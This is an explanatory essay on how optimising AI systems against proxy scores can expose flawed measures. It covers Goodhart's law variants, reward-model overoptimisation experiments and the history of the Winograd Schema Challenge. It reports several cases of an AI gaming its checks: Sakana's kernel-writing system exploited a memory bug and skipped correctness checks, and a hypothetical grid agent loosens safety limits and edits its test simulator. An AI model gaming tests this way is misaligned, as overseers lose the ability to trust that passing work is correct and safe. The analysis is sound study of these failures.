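# Hill-climbing on a proxy objective: how optimising toward a measure can reveal that the measure was the wrong target

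## Measures, targets and what hill-climbing can show

People who build AI systems often want a property that they cannot measure directly, such as skill at mathematics or usefulness to the person asking. So they choose a score that stands in for it, change the system repeatedly, and keep the changes that raise the score. Often this improves the property too, but sometimes it raises only the score, which is evidence that the score was the wrong target.

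In a small example from February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced a system that uses language models to write and refine kernels, the short programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. One outside user got a threefold slowdown instead, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Sakana then apologised and explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and, in a number of cases, had avoided the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reprints the statement. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had in effect graded its own work.

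### The vocabulary

Sakana wanted kernels that were both fast and correct. That was its *target property*, meaning what the developer wants. The benchmark result was the *proxy*, or measure, a score that developers use in place of the property because they can compute it. *Hill-climbing* means repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise the score. A training algorithm, researchers or AI agents may make the changes. The term is common in model development, and Osmani explains it to software engineers as routine practice in *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals*.

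*Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone tries to raise the score. Keeping the fastest of ten thousand candidate kernels applies more pressure than keeping the fastest of ten. A *shortcut* is a way to raise the score without gaining more of the target property. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of a kernel benchmark by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists several: code that calls an existing library instead of doing the task, code that contains a new kernel but never runs it, and code that does nothing and passes because of how the evaluation reuses memory.

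Many of the proxies in AI are benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. How well a benchmark works as a proxy depends on its *construct validity*. The term comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. For language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing under test. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the thing under test is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric counts exact matches with the right answer. A problem with any of these can mean that the score does not support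 the claim. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and found that only 53.4% gave evidence for its construct validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines *contamination* as the presence of benchmark data in a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory. GSM8K is probably contaminated, because scores drop significantly on newly written questions of the same kind. Those new questions serve as a *held-out check*, a second measure of the same property that was not used in the hill-climbing.

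### Goodhart's law and its variants

The best-known warning about such scores comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to try to control inflation, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, and may therefore tolerate manipulation they can see.

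Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached much the same view by studying public programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The law appears in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), and Campbell presented a version of that paper in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. In one of his examples, a schools experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on their pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes Campbell's concern with people who exploit a measure from Goodhart's concern with an inference that fails once the rules change.

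The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier and blunter than Goodhart's, because it drops his "tend to" and doesn't explain why this happens.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms that can cause this. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates all four with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

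In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the largest errors. Height does help in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who stands 6 ft 3. The arithmetic is short. Write the score as M = G + X, where G is the target property and X is independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, a candidate whose score lies d above average has an expected G that lies only

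d × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

above average. With equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes that it is Goodhart's law at all, and there is something to the objection, because in this model nothing has collapsed: a higher score still brings, on average, more of the property. It just brings less than the score suggests.

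The *extremal* variant is more serious. Very high scores may occur only in conditions where the measure no longer tracks the target. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

*Causal* failure happens when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it, such as taking up basketball to grow taller.

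In *adversarial* failure, somebody with other aims learns which measure counts and manipulates it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant include the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Sakana's kernels also fit best in this category, although no ill will was required. The developer rewarded a score, and the search changed a cause of that score that the developer had overlooked.

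The variants often occur together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, applies them to both benchmark scores and reward models, which developers train to score outputs and then use as a training target. It does not claim that all the failures have one cause.

### Why exposure needs a second source of evidence

A score can have several causes, as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) shows clearly. The study asked a range of systems questions about chest X-rays and included a control, MedGemma-27B-text, that never received the images. The control answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. A related model that did receive them, MedGemma-1.5-4B, reached 58.2%, and LLaVA-Med-7B, which was built for medical images, reached only 47.9%. The best system got 68.8%, so the images did help. But it is impossible to tell from the 58.2% score alone how much of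 the result came from the X-ray and how much from medical knowledge, the wording of the question or guessing. On the questions that asked whether a finding was present, always answering "no" scored 52.0%.

Hill-climbing keeps any change that raises the score, whichever of these causes is responsible, and over many rounds it tends to drift towards the cause that raises the score most easily. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a simple model of this by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has several good features, resources are finite, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Under mild conditions, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value, because any resources used there could have been used to increase what the proxy counts. In Neth's example, a department that rewards the number of publications ends up flooding journals with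 variations on the same paper.

Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. Suppose two features, x and y, cannot be negative and are limited by resources to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Climbing the proxy always ends at x ≈ 4.25, y = 0, where the true value is about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4. In both cases the proxy rises to the same final score. The best attainable true value is about 6.64, at x = y ≈ 3.32.

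Anyone who adopts a measure assumes, usually without saying so, that gaining the target property is the easiest way to score well. Sakana, for example, assumed that a kernel could not pass the evaluation without computing the right answer. Light optimisation may never test this assumption, but hard optimisation does, which is also a reason to attack a measure deliberately before adopting it. Finding a shortcut shows that the assumption was false. Finding none counts in the measure's favour, though not conclusively, because a search can miss a shortcut that takes several coordinated steps to reach.

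The score cannot show whether a system has the target property or a good shortcut, because both can produce the same score, and the better the shortcut, the higher the score. Running the test again makes the score more precise but does not show what it measures. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which borrows its concepts of validity from economists' surveys of what people value, notes that reliability is easy to achieve with a language model, since anyone can sample it repeatedly. Even an absurdly high score looks suspicious only to someone who has other information. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who traced the Sakana result to a bug, pointed to a clue in Sakana's own benchmarking, which ran twice and gave wildly different timings.

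Evidence that a measure is the wrong target therefore has to come from outside the measure. In Texarkana it came from an outside evaluator, with the X-ray questions from a control that lacked the images, and with GSM8K from fresh problems. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* builds a separate check into its experiment. AI agents repeatedly optimise kernels and algorithms against an easy-to-compute proxy, and the researchers evaluate the code on real tasks they have held back.

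The second source also has to be independent of the first, which is hard to ensure. Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks of mathematics should together give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any single one, by the law of large numbers. But combining benchmarks doesn't reduce errors that they share. Model size is a likely source of shared error in Kearns's own analysis, because when researchers extract a common factor from many benchmark scores, the way psychologists do, that factor often stands for the size of the model. Two tests that draw on the same leaked web pages, or rely on the same automatic grader, will agree with each other and can both be wrong.

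### Three kinds of fault

When a second source does contradict a score, the cause may be any of three faults, and they call for different repairs.

A *wrong measure* is a score that could be raised without the target property from the start. Overall accuracy on the X-ray questions is a wrong measure of whether a model can read X-rays. Sometimes the problem is more with the claim than with the test. Raji and colleagues object to treating finite, specific datasets as measures of "general" vision or language ability, but accept that these datasets have uses. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but are doubtful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

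A *worn-out measure* once tracked the target property, until leakage or targeted training broke the link. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how, as developers optimise for a benchmark, its correlation with the underlying ability weakens and the score increasingly measures the optimisation. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it, even if no test question ever leaks. Campbell thought that school tests were useful indicators under normal teaching but lost their value once the scores became the goal.

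*Faulty scoring* means errors in the test itself. Human annotators may put wrong answers in the key, or a checker may accept programs it never examined, as Sakana's did. A grader built for one particular method may also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic warns in a guide to testing AI agents that strong models can find creative solutions beyond the limits of a fixed test.

Different checks tell the faults apart. If experts mark the same answers again by hand and the score changes, the scoring was faulty. If the score stays the same but drops on new, unpublished questions of the same kind and difficulty, the measure has worn out. A wrong measure passes both checks, because the shortcut it allows works just as well on new questions. Finding it takes another kind of test, such as withholding the X-ray or watching the system do the real job.

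The marking is worth checking first, because faulty scoring can hide the other two. If a tenth of an answer key is wrong, a model that has mastered the subject will score around 90%, and one that scores 97% has probably been exposed to the key.

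## Reward models: experiments in which the true goal is known

In experiments with reward models, researchers choose the true goal and keep it out of the optimisation. They can measure progress toward it at every step of the climb, solely for the record, which gives them a second source of evidence.

### A gold model in place of people

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer a person would prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. To check how well the chatbot's answers satisfy that judgement as training proceeds, developers would need a great many new human labels at every stage, because the differences are small.

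Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with another reward model. This "gold" model has 6 billion parameters, and its score is defined as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model, the *policy*, against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They set the scale so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

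The researchers applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Gao and colleagues quantified the optimisation pressure using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the new policy than under the old one. If the new policy always gives one answer, which the old policy gave once in a thousand tries, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The standard formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for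 n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. For example, if the original policy only ever gives one answer, best-of-n leaves it unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero whatever n is.

### The rise and the fall

Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

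best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, a is the rate at which early optimisation improves results on the true goal, and b is the rate at which the proxy's faults reduce that gain.

Take best-of-n with the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2. The gold score is then d − 0.2d², which peaks where 1 − 0.4d = 0, at d = 2.5. At d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Turning each d back into a number of samples gives the following:

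| d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Best-of-n is limited in practice because each further step in d takes far more samples than the last, and nobody is going to draw 200 billion answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to them. However, the gold score falls more gradually after its peak under reinforcement learning. By the fitted formula, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as large. For best-of-n, the ratio is exactly 2.

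There is some reason to trust the best-of-n formula, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the result when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula, however, implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start. Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One of the paper's examples uses a proxy with 12 million parameters to choose among answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy's top choice from 10 answers was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice from 30,000 described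 a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. They call this the main limitation of the work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy might match a gold model more closely than it would match people. Both points suggest that the experiment understates the gap between the proxy and human judgement.

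Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences between answers. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's verdicts on the summaries as the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The d(a − b·log d) formula fitted well, though a quadratic in d did about equally well. Runs with a loose limit on KL divergence peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost at once, and it relied most heavily on a simple feature, the length of the answer. A policy's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was only weakly related to the quality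 of its own summaries.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) overstates the evidence when it says that the curves of Gao and colleagues prove Goodhart's law. Whether optimising a proxy lowers the property it is meant to measure depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

### What moved the peak

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, the gold score reached a higher peak with larger proxies, and the coefficient *b* fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with proxy size, so with a larger proxy the gold score rose no faster at first but started to fall later.

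More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, because repetition gave the proxy no new information about the goal. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the score substantially.

In a brief test, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is only weak evidence that stronger models are no more prone to exploiting a proxy's faults, because the test covered just two sizes and used models from 2022. Gao and colleagues also caution that their formulas may stop holding once a model is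 capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

Developers rely on a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence and so holds the policy near its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalised policy ended at a smaller KL divergence, and at any given divergence it had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised policy but no measurably higher gold score. Gao and colleagues add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

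They also calculated, but did not test, what should happen if developers collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy along the way. If a and b stay the same in every round, k rounds add b·d·log k to the final gold score, entirely by slowing its fall.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same effect, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

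### The cost of selection

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law accounts for some of the shortfall, and its formula takes only a few lines to derive.

Write the score as S = G + X, with quality G and error X independent and normal as before, and both averaging zero. Now look for the fraction k of the score that best predicts quality. It is the k that leaves a remainder, G − kS, with no correlation to the score:

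Cov(G − kS, S) = Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(X)) = 0

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

With normal variables, no correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score and a candidate with score s has an expected quality of ks.

Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, so k = 0.8. A candidate that scores 5 above average is then, on average, 4 above average in quality, and the other 1 is error. For a candidate that scores 10 above average, those figures are 8 and 2. Since average quality keeps rising with the score, someone who climbs this proxy has no reason to stop except the resources it takes.

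So, as Gao and colleagues point out, this mechanism alone cannot produce the hump. It can only make the climb less steep, which lowers a in their formulas. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of b, to the extremal variant, in which optimisation carries the policy beyond the range of the data the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones. This division between a and b is an interpretation, since the experiment did not measure the two mechanisms separately.

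The derivation assumed normal errors, and its result can change if the errors are *heavy-tailed*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal or exponential curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether pushing a measure to extremes helps, does nothing or does harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the gain can disappear if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required score rises, the average quality of the candidates that reach it then returns to the average of all candidates.

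Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Candidates that score above 4 are on average about 1.1 better than the rest, those above 10 only about 0.3 better, and those above 100 about 0.03. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand draws, while a quality above 10 practically never occurs, so a score that high is almost always due to error. As the threshold goes up, average quality therefore rises and then falls, even though the error is independent of quality, but it falls only to where it started. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same result, uses "catastrophic" in this limited sense of losing everything gained.

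The KL penalty also fails when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence, by behaving normally nearly all the time and very rarely producing an output that the proxy enormously overrates.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 outputs of a chat model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous and the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. If reward models generally lack heavy tails, then heavy tails do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. The more likely cause is that error and quality are not independent, because whatever earns an undeserved score also makes the answer worse.

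Dependence can do damage even when the proxy is right on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but affects only middling candidates. All of the very highest scores then go to middling candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where quality and error are both normal but correlated, with covariance c. The fraction k becomes

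k = (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c)

As long as quality varies more than error, k stays positive and climbing still improves quality. If error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with quality, k can turn negative. With Var(G) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, k is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors coincide with low quality, and raising the score drives quality to its lowest possible value.

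### How far more feedback goes

If a proxy fails because it knows too little about the goal, developers can buy more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that this helped but could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the attainable gain grows in proportion to

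√min(log M, K)

Aouad and colleagues treat optimisation as picking one response from a pool whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed. Optimising to a KL divergence of K selects about as strongly as choosing the best of e^K candidates, and the best of that many normal draws lies at most about √(2K) standard deviations above average. The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the proxy contains no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed that from choosing the best of those 2M, which is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. The gain is bounded by the lower of the two limits. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound.

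Suppose K is large enough not to matter, and a developer goes from a thousand comparisons to a million. The logarithm doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the attainable gain rises by a factor of √2, an increase of about 40%.

The figure depends on a simplification. The full bound has log(1 + 2pM) in place of log M, where p is the share of responses relevant to any one prompt. If p is one in a hundred, the same thousandfold increase raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.8, which is still a small gain for such a large increase.

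The experiment copies the design of Gao and colleagues with newer and larger models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from real users, generated 600 responses to each with a language model, and used the gold model to compare the responses in pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses, and they recorded the highest average gain in gold score that each proxy reached.

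For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form constant + slope × √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak (R² = 0.992), compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M and 80.3% for one in √M. Across all proxy sizes, the curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. Replacing best-of-n with a calculation that imitates ideal reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

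Returns clearly diminish steeply, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. √log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit rests on ten trained proxies, and the added constant means that measured gains need not follow the 1.4 ratio exactly. The best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a K of about 8, while log 300,000 is about 12.6. Taken literally, the short formula therefore implies that the gain should have levelled off at around 3,000 comparisons, but it kept rising. A small p could explain this, but the experiment did not measure p.

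Developers can use Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that K should grow in step with log M. Moving the policy less than that wastes some of the feedback, while moving it further risks optimising for the proxy's errors.

### Capable agents and fixed goals

Choosing among a few thousand answers is mild optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more capable agent that knows how its environment works and maximises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes.

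Marklund and colleagues begin by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it does little good and little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it performs far worse because it is able to change the world into something nobody wanted. The researchers call performance catastrophic when it drops below a chosen threshold between these two levels.

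Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. An incompetent agent could not have done this, since nobody would have accepted its code.

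A designer can patch any one fault of this kind after spotting it. The paper's main theorem concerns how much the score must convey about the designer's wishes to be safe without patching:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome from all the others. The division by p is needed because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable in the world as it is, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p alternatives.

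If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.001, on a scale where 1 is ideal, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the score must carry at least 4 billion bits. One comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons, while the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues has 300,000. These inputs are invented, however. Nobody has measured p for a real system, and the number of bits required is proportional to 1/p.

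The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. This is the weakest point of the argument, because reward models are useful precisely when they generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues offer a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between them. They argue that the requirement stays about as large, but they assume that outcomes in the same cluster are attainable in the same circumstances. A cluster with more varied members would be easier to reach, and the requirement would shrink.

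The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a score is allowed to carry about the designer's wishes, as long as it is more than none, some score and some level of optimisation pressure will make the agent do better than an ignorant one. The only condition is that policies that look equally good to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in how good they are. A slightly informative score can shift the agent's choice towards the better ones, provided that a limit on KL divergence stops it from optimising further. Limiting the agent's capability in this way makes the poor proxy useful, but also limits how much good the agent can do. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the goal while the agent works as a possible alternative.

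Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable level of optimisation pressure exists, but gives no way to find it. The proxy score doesn't show where to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. Gao and colleagues could see where to stop because they had the gold score, but the developer of a chatbot trained partly on its users' ratings has no such score.

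## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a test of common sense solved by other means

Nobody has a gold model of common sense. A researcher who wants to know whether a program has any must choose a task that seems to need it. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. This is his best-known example:

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.

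The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second, the suitcase. Most people get both right without noticing the ambiguity. Such a pair is called a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has one about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

Levesque wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well with jokes and evasions. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a longer version of the proposal from 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explain how the twin sentences should defeat tricks. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the nearer noun is right about one twin and wrong about the other, so it averages 50%. The only useful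 clue is the word that changes, which they call the special word. They thought that to use this clue, a program would have to know that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words like "feared" and "advocated" could give the answer.

Levesque and colleagues claimed that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense. Their weaker claim was that it is behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person. They expected success to come from writing down everyday knowledge in a formal language and building programs to reason with it. They were willing to accept statistical methods if those worked better ("so be it"), but thought that using statistics without any knowledge of the world would go against the spirit of the test.

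### Conditions that were hard to check

Two of the designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later helped to write a history of the challenge. There, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions for a valid schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The natural reading of the pronoun differs between them.
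4. Simple rules about which words can go together do not settle the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills cannot be pregnant.
5. Counting how often words occur together does not settle it either. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is "going so fast" fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand.

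Only the first two conditions are easy to check. The line between rules about word meanings and common sense is often unclear. Whether a schema meets the fifth condition, which the designers called "Google-proof", depends on whose text one counts, and Google gives different people different results. As far as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether readers overlook the ambiguity.

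Invalid schemas got into the collection as a result. In one, Joe sells his house, buys another nearby and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". When the historians searched in May 2021, Google reported 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for moving out of "his new house". Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, call the Google-proof condition the hardest to meet.

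That mattered because pairing the sentences rules out any clue that is the same in both, but not clues in the special word itself. Only the fourth and fifth conditions protected against clues of that second kind.

Valid schemas were also slow to write. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The version that researchers usually report on has only 273 sentences, so luck can affect scores. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) calculated in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that if ten programs guess at random, the best of them has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%.

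### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest once, in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Six systems from four teams entered. The qualifying round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from published writing and without twins. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best score was 58.3%, after the organisers had corrected a punctuation problem in the input. Winning required at least 90%, so no system reached the second round, which would have used real schemas. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) report that when the organisers tested a larger set of their materials on 21 people, 91% of the answers matched the intended ones.

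Later scores come from the 273 sentences, so they are not strictly comparable with the contest result. A rule-based system that searched the web for evidence scored 57.1% on those sentences in 2018, and a group of 14 language models scored 63.7%.

A language model can estimate how probable any piece of text is. The researchers replaced "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and chose whichever sentence the model rated more probable. This procedure never looks up a fact about sizes. The model may have learned such facts from its training text, or it may have learned only which words tend to go together.

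The next jump came from *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. In May 2019, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues reached 72.5% by fine-tuning BERT, a language model from Google, on two sets of sentences (*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*). One was an existing collection of about 1,300 pronoun problems, similar to Winograd schemas but easier. The other had 2.4 million examples, which they generated automatically by hiding the second mention of a noun in sentences from Wikipedia.

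Nearly all of the improvement came from the small set. BERT scored 61.9% both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the Wikipedia examples alone, but 71.4% after fine-tuning on the small set alone. The researchers also trained BERT on two different halves of the small set. It scored 70.3% with the half made up of complete pairs and 66.3% with the half containing one sentence from each pair. That suggests that training on complete pairs helped the model with the pairs in the test, although the difference amounts to only 11 test sentences.

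In *WINOGRANDE* (November 2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on about 41,000 new problems that they had paid crowd workers to write. The model scored 90.1% on the 273 sentences. People had scored 92.1% on a large part of the same collection.

Leaked answers probably do not explain the climb. If they did, scores should have been clearly lower on WNLI, a related benchmark whose test set was built from previously unreleased schemas. The best system reached 89.0% on it in June 2019.

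### What the score contained

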